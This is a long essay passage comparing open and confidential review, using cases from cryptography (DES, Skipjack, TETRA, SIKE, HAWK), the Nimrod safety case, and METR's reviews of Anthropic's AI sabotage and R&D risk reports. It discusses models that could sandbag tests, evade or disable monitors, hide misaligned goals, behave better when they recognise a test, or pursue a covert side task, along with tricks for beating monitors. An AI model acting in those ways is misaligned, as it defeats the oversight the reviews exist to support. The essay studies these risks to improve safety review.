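Anderson's result rests on four assumptions:

- There are enough faults for the statistics to work.
- The faults are independent and follow the same statistical pattern.
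- People discover them at random.
- The makers fix them as soon as anyone finds them.

He compared it to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue. When European governments auctioned mobile phone licences, some raised a lot of money and others very little, because real auctions aren't well behaved. The theorem is useful because it directs attention to the conditions that make revenues differ.

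*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* lists many ways in which real systems break the assumptions. Faults are often related, so one published attack can lead to several more. Makers are slow to fix faults, and IBM reportedly fixed those in its mainframes on the eighth report. Anderson's team once gave a company time to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame. Evaluators paid by the maker are often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders, who can be more motivated. For example, German students worked hard to break Sky TV's encryption in the early 1990s because they had lost legal access to *Star Trek*. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may also write it more carefully, which lowers K.

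The points about motivation favour publishing the reasoning in a safety case. Its writers might take more care if they expect outsiders to read it, and a laboratory that pays its own reviewers probably has too few hostile ones. But a case with three supporting claims may contain only two or three serious mistakes, which is too few for the formula to apply, and those mistakes may share a cause. If the hypothetical model can fail tests on purpose, it may also be good at evading the monitor, so two of the three claims could fail together.

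### Ten million hours against one thousand

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives an example in which the defender is in a much worse position. A large program has a million faults, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An Irish Republican Army attacker trying to break into a British Army computer can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing, while the army's defender can spend ten million.

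With a million faults to find, someone finds one every 1,000 hours (a billion divided by a million). So in the first year:

- the attacker finds about one fault
- the defender finds about 10,000
- the chance that the defender has found the attacker's fault is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%

After ten years, the defender's chance of having found the attacker's fault is still only 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Anderson gave first-year figures of 100,000 faults found and a 10% chance, which would require a defender with ten times as many hours. He thought the defender would find the attacker's fault within ten years. The correct figures strengthen his conclusion, because the defender works 10,000 times as much as the attacker but would need 230 years for a 90% chance of finding one particular fault.

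Openness helps the attacker more than the defender here. If publishing the code made every fault five times easier to find, the attacker would find five a year, and the defender's chance of knowing about each one would rise only to about 5%. The attacker would finish the year with nearly five working attacks instead of one. The K/t formula doesn't apply, because the defender has hardly reduced the number of faults.

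Inputs that make a large AI model misbehave may well be like this, vast in number and each hard to find. One remedy Anderson considers is making the critical part of a system small enough for people to find its faults. He doubted that software companies would do it, but the reasoning in a safety case can already be small. A good critic could go through every claim in the invented safety case in a day and have a fair chance of finding what was wrong, whereas nobody could list all the actions that would get past the monitor. This is a strong argument for publishing the reasoning even if the laboratory keeps the monitor settings secret.

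### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, developed his ideas about pits and cameras into a more general model. He told the Full Disclosure mailing list that he was asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption about ciphers applies to other things. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while wartime posters warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire resolves the conflict by asking separately how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The table gives his name for each combination, with parts of an AI safety case that seem to belong there.

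| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: standard test methods, the fact that a monitor exists | Open source: claims, reasoning, total test results, retired test questions |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: current monitor settings, unused test questions, network defences | Information sharing: a working trick for beating the monitor, the list of removed documents |

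Swire thought that supporters of open source often underestimated how much disclosure helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* gives some evidence for this. It compared fully disclosed software flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way, and found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure.

The value of publishing also depends heavily on who has to act on the information. An army knows who its defenders are and can order them to change their defences, so it gains little from telling the world. Disclosure is more useful when many outsiders need to protect themselves and nobody can tell them without also telling the attackers. A laboratory is like the army when it comes to its own monitor, because its engineers can change a setting the same day without telling anyone. But if the laboratory's reasoning contains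 a mistake, other laboratories may have made the same one, and the laboratory can't know in advance which outsider will notice.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI is like software, where disclosure often favours defence because flaws are easy to patch. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, but they were writing about research that people could misuse directly, such as work on text generators. A mistake in a safety case is much easier to deal with, since the laboratory can correct the faulty step or withdraw the claim.

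Their warning does apply to tricks for beating monitors, especially if a trick works on several companies' models and nobody knows how to stop it. They argue that publication most helps people who have the skill to use a discovery but not to make it. Hiding the trick would therefore do more to stop ordinary criminals than a capable intelligence agency, which might find it anyway. The laboratory could tell other developers in confidence while they all work on a fix. Once they have one, the trick moves from the information-sharing box to the open-source box, and there is little security reason to keep hiding it.

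## What open and closed review have found in cryptography, software and aviation

Knowing whom a secret helps doesn't tell a laboratory how likely its reviewers are to find a mistake. Cryptographers, programmers and aircraft engineers have used both open and closed review for about fifty years, and serious errors have got past both. When closed review failed, some reviewers had never reached the faulty part, some knew about the fault and kept quiet, and some signed without reading.

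### DES and the attack its designers kept to themselves

A team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA, and the US government made it a national standard in 1977. The government published the whole cipher, but IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for its design secret, including those for the eight lookup tables that each turn six bits of scrambled message into four.

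They were hiding an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. Someone who tries to trace a single message through DES soon gets lost, because the cipher mixes in bits of the unknown key at each of its sixteen rounds. The attack follows the difference between two messages instead. Let ⊕ stand for comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. If a and b are the two inputs to a table and k is the part of the key mixed into both, then

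(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

and the key has cancelled out. An attacker who knows the difference going into a table can often guess the difference coming out. With enough pairs of messages, the guesses reveal the key.

IBM's designers chose the tables to make those guesses unreliable. For any given input difference, a table's 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs. The designers let at most eight of those pairs produce the same output difference, so a guess is right at most a quarter of the time. Coppersmith explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that an attacker's pattern of differences must pass through at least 1.6 tables per round on average. Over the twelve rounds that the best attacks have to predict, that is about 19 tables. If the tables behave independently, the pattern holds for at most one pair of messages in 4^19, or about 275 billion.

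IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis in 1974, about sixteen years before outsiders published it. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on the attack in 1988 and published it soon after. To use it on DES, an attacker would have to get the target to encrypt about 2^47 messages of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, considered infeasible. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* includes a note, added shortly before the book went to press, saying that Coppersmith had just revealed IBM's early knowledge of the attack.

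So a small closed group was far ahead of every researcher working in the open, and its work held up. It kept the attack secret because the attack works on many ciphers and the NSA didn't want other countries to benefit from it. But the secrecy left designers elsewhere building ciphers without knowing about the attack, and a Japanese cipher called FEAL was among the first to be broken once outsiders discovered it. The secrecy also led many people to suspect that the government was hiding a trapdoor in DES. Coppersmith wrote partly to counter that suspicion, explaining that the secrecy had protected "hidden strengths of the algorithm, not hidden weaknesses".

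Outside critics found weaknesses in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that its 56-bit key was too short, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a key in less than three days. In the early 1990s, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published linear cryptanalysis, an attack that DES resists less well than the earlier differential cryptanalysis. All of them could study DES because the government had published the algorithm, though not the reasoning behind its design. An AI laboratory would be in a similar position if it let anyone test its model but kept its safety argument secret.

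### Five experts and a secret cipher

The 1993 review of Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher, is probably the closest precedent for confidential review of AI. That April, the White House announced an encryption scheme that would let the police listen in with legal authority. Telephones and computers would contain chips, the best known of which was Clipper, that encrypted messages with Skipjack. People had little reason to trust a secret cipher from a codebreaking agency, so the president promised that respected outsiders would examine it and report publicly.

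NIST invited eleven experts to review the Skipjack cipher. They would need a security clearance and could not reveal how the cipher worked when discussing their findings. Six declined, and the five who accepted included Walter Tuchman, who had worked on DES at IBM, and Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. They met for three days in June and three in July. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) gave their verdict on 28 July.

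NSA staff answered all the reviewers' questions. Skipjack's designer explained every feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many of them for a year or more. Between the meetings, the reviewers ran their own tests on an NSA supercomputer with help from NSA programmers. They also asked Hellman, the critic of DES, what to test. But they acknowledged that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many years, so they concentrated on "reviewing NSA's design and evaluation process", which mostly meant judging whether the NSA had been careful.

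They reached three conclusions. The first concerned an attacker who simply tries every key. Skipjack's key had 80 bits, 24 more than DES's, which meant doubling the work 24 times. If the cost of computing halves every eighteen months, breaking Skipjack would cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993 after

24 × 1.5 = 36 years

Skipjack's reviewers also saw no significant risk of a faster attack. They concluded that its strength didn't depend on keeping the design secret, since they had assumed throughout that the attacker knew it. The secrecy instead protected the NSA's design techniques and stopped people from building compatible devices that left out the police access.

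As far as anyone knows, the reviewers were right about the cipher. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov soon found a way to break a version with 31 of the 32 rounds slightly faster than by trying every key, but the attack didn't work on the full cipher. The security margin was smaller than "no significant risk" suggests, and outside cryptographers could measure it only once they had the design.

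The flaw was in another part of the system. The reviewers had heard a briefing on the police access feature and wrote that users' security depended on the system as a whole. But parts of it were still being designed, so they left the evaluation of the whole system for a later report.

Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, examined one of the chips in 1994. The NSA had given it to him on a card and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish whatever he found. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that most critics were asking either political questions or ones that only someone with classified information could answer. He asked how the chip stopped users from disabling police access, which he could investigate by experiment.

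Before two chips could communicate, the sender had to transmit a field of 128 bits for the police:

- 32 bits identified the chip
- 80 bits held the key for that conversation, itself encrypted
- 16 bits were a checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to test whether the field was genuine

The receiving chip didn't know the other chip's identity or secret key, so it couldn't verify the first two items and relied entirely on the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a meaningless field passes about once in 65,536 tries. Users could have the card try random fields until one passed, then use Skipjack at full strength without the police being able to recover anything.

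The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page. Some AT&T executives couldn't see why an employee would publish flaws in a product the company sold, but the managers of Bell Laboratories backed Blaze. NIST (1994) replied that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the feature. If so, people inside the government knew about the weakness before Blaze made it public. Blaze doesn't claim to have ended the scheme. He thinks it would have failed anyway because the chips were expensive and a database of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target.

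Blaze had much less information than the five reviewers and never saw the cipher. His advantages were a working device, months to experiment with it, freedom to choose his own questions and permission to publish. The reviewers' verdict was sound, but a reader could easily have taken it as an endorsement of Clipper. In the invented safety case, confidential reviewers might likewise confirm that the monitor catches 98% of planted actions, without anyone asking whether the model could switch the monitor off.

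### TETRA, where the reviewers knew

TETRA is a European radio standard from the 1990s. Police forces and armies use it in many countries, as do operators of railways, pipelines and power grids. Most of the standard is public, but for more than two decades its encryption algorithms were available only to manufacturers and a few others who signed strict confidentiality agreements.

In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe how they obtained the algorithms without signing anything. They broke through the protections on an ordinary Motorola radio and extracted the code. They then found five serious flaws, two of them critical. One was in TEA1, the version approved for general use around the world. TEA1 took an 80-bit key, but a hidden step reduced it to 32 bits, which let the researchers find the key on a laptop in less than a minute. At one minute for 32 bits,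 a true 80-bit key would take 2^48 minutes, or about 535 million years.

The people who reviewed TEA1 in private knew about the key reduction. Philips developed the cipher in 1996 and 1997 for the European standards body ETSI, and other members of ETSI's group of cryptographers evaluated it. According to Crypto Museum, one of the developers said that the reduction was part of the specification, clearly visible in the code and necessary for export approval. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, also cited export approval in Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. Asked why nobody had told users about the shorter key, he replied that the algorithms were private.

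More experts under the same agreement wouldn't have helped, because the reviewers already knew about the weakness and couldn't disclose it. A railway company choosing radios had no way to find out about it. Some attackers may have known, since Computer Weekly reports that the weakness may have been an open secret in some circles for years.

Murgatroyd, defending ETSI, fairly pointed out that all the flaws except the one in TEA1 were in the public part of the standard. Anyone could have read that part for twenty years, and apparently nobody reported the flaws. Meijer and colleagues agree that outsiders could have found one of the worst flaws without the secret algorithms. They suspect that the secrecy discouraged people from studying any of the standard, which is plausible but hard to test.

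The secret ciphers weren't all weak, either. Murgatroyd said that TEA2, which European police use, had held up. TEA3 contained an odd-looking table, and one cryptographer told Zetter that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and predicted a published attack within a year. British government cryptographers had assured Murgatroyd that the table was harmless, but Zetter objected that they would say so whether or not it was true. Gregor Leander, a professor at Ruhr University Bochum, then examined the table with his team. They thought it was poorly made but couldn't find a way to exploit it. The government cryptographers seem to have been right, but outsiders had little reason to believe them until someone independent could examine the table.

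When Zetter spoke to Murgatroyd, ETSI had already written replacement algorithms and planned to keep those secret too, on the strong recommendation of governments. Murgatroyd saw nothing wrong with Zetter's suggestion that independent researchers examine secret algorithms and publish their findings once ETSI had fixed the problems. In October 2023 the committee reached what ETSI (2023) called a full consensus to publish all the algorithms, old and new. According to iTnews' *ETSI to publish TETRA cryptography algorithms*, ETSI said that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a system is in wide use. The Dutch researchers later examined the extra layer of encryption that ETSI's defenders had recommended as a safeguard, and found flaws there too, according to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*.

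### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. An independent adviser had signed off the aircraft's safety case, which was completed the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Preparing the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

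Three organisations could have caught the mistake. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft had both labels. At the handover meetings, BAE deliberately didn't tell its customer how much was unfinished. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team didn't read the reports carefully and later classified the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting, then signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

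QinetiQ had access to the reports, was qualified to assess them and had the job of studying them, but didn't. Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An outsider who hears only that an independent adviser approved a safety case can't tell whether the adviser read it.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base took no part in writing its safety case, and that very few knew it existed. They knew the aircraft best, and the crews had a stronger motive than others to read the case because they risked their lives in the aircraft. He wanted future cases to be short and easy to understand, with their workings visible on the outside like those of the Pompidou Centre, and he wanted front-line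 staff to help write them. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that their writers wouldn't start by assuming safety, much as Greenblatt now wants AI companies to write risk reports. He didn't ask for safety cases to be made public. At an AI laboratory, the equivalent of the Nimrod's crew would be the engineers who work with the model every day, and they could read the full safety case without anyone publishing it.

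### The seeds nobody explained

Secrecy also causes trouble when nothing is wrong. People who use elliptic curves for encryption or signatures have to agree on particular curves. The NSA supplied several for a US standard adopted in 2000. Each came from a "seed", a long number that anyone could run through a public scrambling function to get the curve. The function made it impractical to pick a curve first and then find a seed for it. But if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried seeds until it hit a weak curve, then published that seed as if it were random.

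The NSA never explained where the seeds came from, and some cryptographers suspected this kind of backdoor for decades. One of the agency's employees had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people searched for the phrase. Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer in 2023. On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal Claude model had found the seeds' origin in less than half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator initialized from the computer's clock, not from a joke phrase. Valsorda reproduced the result, which makes a backdoor much less plausible.

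The NSA's silence about DES at least kept a powerful attack secret, but here its silence seems to have protected nothing, and the agency may simply have lost the record. One sentence in the standard would have prevented most of the suspicion. A safety case contains many similar arbitrary choices. If the invented laboratory doesn't say why it stopped testing after 200 attempts, a critic may wonder whether the next one succeeded.

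The suspicion also led people to look for a weakness in the wrong place. If Valsorda's guess about the December announcements is correct, 256-bit curves have a serious weakness in the mathematics they all share, unrelated to the seeds. Researchers had studied that mathematics openly since the 1980s without finding the weakness.

### What open review missed

SIKE is a better documented failure of open review. It was a post-quantum scheme built on SIDH, which dated from 2011, and it entered NIST's public competition in 2017. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept it as one of four candidates for further study. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that broke both SIDH and SIKE. It could recover a key for the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

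The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani, a pure mathematician, had published in 1997, before SIDH existed. For eleven years after SIDH appeared, nobody who knew the theorem well applied it to the problem. Publishing a design gives everyone a chance to find the flaw, but the one person with the right knowledge may be working on something else. Few people depended on SIKE when it was broken, and everyone learned of the attack on the same day, so its users were much better off than those of TEA1.

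HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, had been through two years of expert review in another NIST competition when Anthropic attacked it in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, one researcher developed the attack with Claude Mythos Preview in a week. The model's work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Paganini (2026), in *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research*, concluded that the model had achieved something that two years of human review had not.

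That is true, but the review period hadn't ended, and nobody was using HAWK. Public competitions are meant to expose designs to attack before anyone depends on them. Because the design was public, an outsider with a new tool could try it on HAWK without asking permission.

### Why famous cases mislead

It would be a mistake to count these cases and declare a winner, because outsiders hear about closed work only in certain circumstances.

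| Case | Who could look at first | For how long | How everyone else found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design reasons for DES | IBM and the NSA | About 16 years | Outsiders rediscovered the attack |
| Skipjack | NSA staff, then five outsiders as well | About 11 years, the last five with outsiders | The NSA declassified it |
| TETRA ciphers | Manufacturers and ETSI's experts | More than 20 years | Researchers extracted them from a radio |
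| Nimrod safety case | BAE, the ministry and QinetiQ | About five years | The aircraft crashed |
| SIKE | Anyone | 11 years, counting SIDH | Two mathematicians posted an attack |
| HAWK | Anyone | Two years | Anthropic published an attack |

A secret system that works well usually stays secret, and so does one that a foreign intelligence agency is exploiting. Blaze believed in 2011 that Skipjack was still the only cipher of its kind from the NSA that the public had seen. Researchers also tend to investigate systems they already distrust. Suppose 20 of 100 secret ciphers are weak. If outsiders follow rumours and get hold of a quarter of the weak ones but only 5% of the sound ones, they will see five weak ciphers and four sound ones. They might conclude that more than half of secret ciphers are weak, rather than a fifth.

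Safety cases have the same selection problem, because inquiries are held into aircraft that crash, not those that fly safely. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson criticised the safety engineer Nancy Leveson for giving Nimrod so much space in a paper about safety cases, and thought that published data from North Sea oil didn't support such a gloomy view. Selection can also bias the evidence in favour of secrecy. People cite DES because its designers turned out to have been brilliant, and an average closed team wouldn't have become a famous example.

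The cases show how reviews can fail, but not how likely the next confidential review is to fail in the same way. TETRA shows that users can remain unaware of a weakness that every reviewer knows about, and Nimrod shows that an independent adviser can sign a safety case without reading it.

### Counting flaws instead of telling stories

Researchers can avoid some of this bias by counting all the reported flaws in a piece of software. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, did so in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). If finding and publishing flaws makes software safer, the supply of flaws should shrink, and people should find fewer new ones in a given program each year. Rescorla looked for this decline in several widely used programs and found no clear evidence of it. The data were consistent with people finding flaws at the same rate indefinitely.

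Publishing a flaw helps attackers, but this is acceptable if one of them would soon have found the same flaw. If there are so many flaws that removing one hardly makes a difference, the attacker would probably have found a different one. Rescorla found no reason in the data to believe that disclosure reduced the total harm from break-ins.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?* (2006). They studied fifteen versions of OpenBSD, the operating system led by de Raadt, over seven and a half years. Its developers are known for searching their own code for flaws. Ozment and Schechter separated the code present when the study began from code added later, because a growing program can gain new flaws as fast as it loses old ones, which would hide any improvement.

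"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?", a study of the OpenBSD operating system, found that 62% of the reported flaws were already there when the study began, and that people reported fewer of these old flaws as time went on. The supply of old flaws therefore shrank, as Anderson's theory assumes, but slowly, since half of them took at least 2.6 years to be found.

Neither study compared open code with closed code directly, and neither looked at safety arguments, which have too few mistakes to count this way. The slow pace of review is the finding that carries over most easily. If it took years to remove half of the known old flaws from one of the world's most carefully checked programs, a laboratory shouldn't conclude much when no one reports a flaw in its safety case in the first month after publication.

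### When AI does the reviewing

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in OpenBSD that would let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The flaw was 27 years old, so it existed for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and human readers missed it for another two decades.

AI models are also becoming good at attacking ciphers in general. In July 2026, researchers from Anthropic and several universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that each of the five models tested broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to twelve full-strength schemes on the harder level.

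The attack on HAWK cost $100,000, which weakens one of the main arguments for openness. Schneier argued in 1999 that no company could afford the thousands of hours of expert work that a public competition attracts, but many companies could afford $100,000. A laboratory with a secret data filter could use a team of models to find holes in it without showing it to anyone outside.

Secrecy also protects less than it used to. Meijer and colleagues needed considerable skill to extract the TETRA algorithms from a radio, and that kind of difficulty has long been the main protection for closed code. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview could also find flaws in closed programs by reconstructing readable code from them. In the example from Anderson's theory, an attacker who couldn't see the code worked at a fifth of the normal speed and needed 50,000 hours to find a fault. If an AI model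 let the attacker work at two thirds of the normal speed, the time needed would fall to 15,000 hours.

People who can tell whether the AI is right are now scarce. The model found the other attack that Anthropic published in July, on a weakened version of AES, without human help. The Hacker News reports that two researchers then spent several hundred hours over nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. The problem is worse for volunteers who maintain open code, because anyone can send them a report. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used by a huge number of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after people flooded them with worthless reports written by AI.

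A company that reviews its secrets with its own models avoids a flood of outside reports, but it also decides which findings to check and which to ignore. BAE knew that 40% of the Nimrod's hazards were open. A more thorough search would have lengthened that list, but the ministry's team would still have had to read it.

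## What outside reviewers of AI safety reports have found, with and without confidential access

A company that reviews its own secrets can ignore whatever it finds. One remedy is to show the full safety argument to an outsider who can then tell the public something useful. The five experts who examined Skipjack could give a verdict but couldn't describe the cipher. METR and Anthropic have tried a more open arrangement since October 2025, in which the reviewer says publicly what kind of material the company withheld and whether it affected the verdict. Readers then rely on the reviewer's word about the gaps rather than the company's.

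### Four tests of a redaction

When Anthropic asked for public comments on its redactions in 2025, METR applied four tests:

- scope, meaning what kind of material the company removed and how much
- justification, meaning whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the company gave in public
- balance, meaning whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency
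- materiality, meaning whether the removed material bears on any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report

A reviewer who applied these tests to the invented laboratory's secret data filter could confirm that only the recipe was missing, and that the recipe would help someone undo the filter. Balance is a matter of judgement, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back might favour the company. The laboratory would have the most trouble with materiality, because the filter is one of three supports for its top claim and the public version gives no figure for how well it works.

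As METR worded it, the materiality test covers only the reviewer's disagreements. That is narrower than readers need, because a hidden passage can also be the main reason the reviewer agrees. In practice METR went beyond that wording, which is how the public learned that an unpublished estimate of effective compute had influenced its view of Opus 4.

### An answer Anthropic had to correct

In the 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked the company to confirm each one. This led to the review's most useful discovery, which was unrelated to redactions. Several of the assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to carry out such plans without mentioning them.

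Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the company had been hiding this, and it seems not to have known. But a reader of the published report could not have discovered the mistake.

METR's other checks were weaker. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It also couldn't verify the estimates of effective compute itself. Its methods were good protection against honest mistakes, but METR admitted that they would not have stood up to a developer who was trying to game the review.

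An early version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were no longer listed. The main remaining disagreement was about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that recognising a test or keeping quiet about a bad motive might be simple enough for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. It still agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

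### When the explanation stays in private correspondence

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed the company's argument about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages and marked each with a footnote, giving intellectual property as the reason for four and public safety for the fifth. METR had minor objections to two of these labels, because one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and removing the public safety passage also protected Anthropic's own operations. METR thought the company could have published part of one passage with little downside. The hidden text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

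Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of what it said never appeared in the report. METR didn't review whether that information should have been included. For example, Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and METR objected that nobody had explained why. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained in private, so the public knows that the explanation satisfied METR but not what it was.

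In another case, Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in one of its experiments, which measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. Readers could not have learned of either exchange by counting the redactions in the public report.

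Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace its researchers came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. In the final results, none of them believed that better tools could make the model a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. But METR pointed out that, according to the system card, three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but couldn't tell how much.

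Even taken at face value, 0 out of 16 is thin evidence. If the employees were a random sample, the formula used earlier for the 200 failed attempts gives a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

so about one in six of the company's researchers could have held the opposite view. Before the follow-up, the share in the survey was 5 out of 16, or 31%.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with some steps in the argument. It recorded its view as "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Its main worry was that models may recognise a test and behave better during it. METR also said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is reassurance that no reviewer can have before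 a model's release.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's comments, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. METR then published both versions of the review. It recommends the first to readers because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. This is good practice, since readers can't tell from the final version of a safety case how much it depended on reviewers' help.

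In 2025, METR had also raised the problem of models recognising tests. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed this problem as a limitation of its argument, along with the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, the model family whose safety was in question.

### A bad argument for a conclusion METR accepted

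In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Part of the problem was another use of survey evidence. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

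METR said that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. Readers would not have learned this from a simple verdict of "safe". METR's reliance on other evidence matters because the company will have to make a similar argument about its next model, when the outside evidence may be less reassuring.

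The February report also shows why counting redactions is a poor way to measure openness. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions, but according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. California's law requires developers to describe and justify what they cut from a document, but this doesn't cover evidence that was never in the document.

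### November 2026, when the redactions mattered

METR's next large project was to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

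They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers say they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

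In its two reviews of sabotage reports, METR reassured readers that the hidden material made little difference or that withholding it was appropriate. Here it could only tell them how much they were missing. Knowing this stops readers from mistaking the published evidence for the whole case, but it doesn't help them decide whether METR is right.

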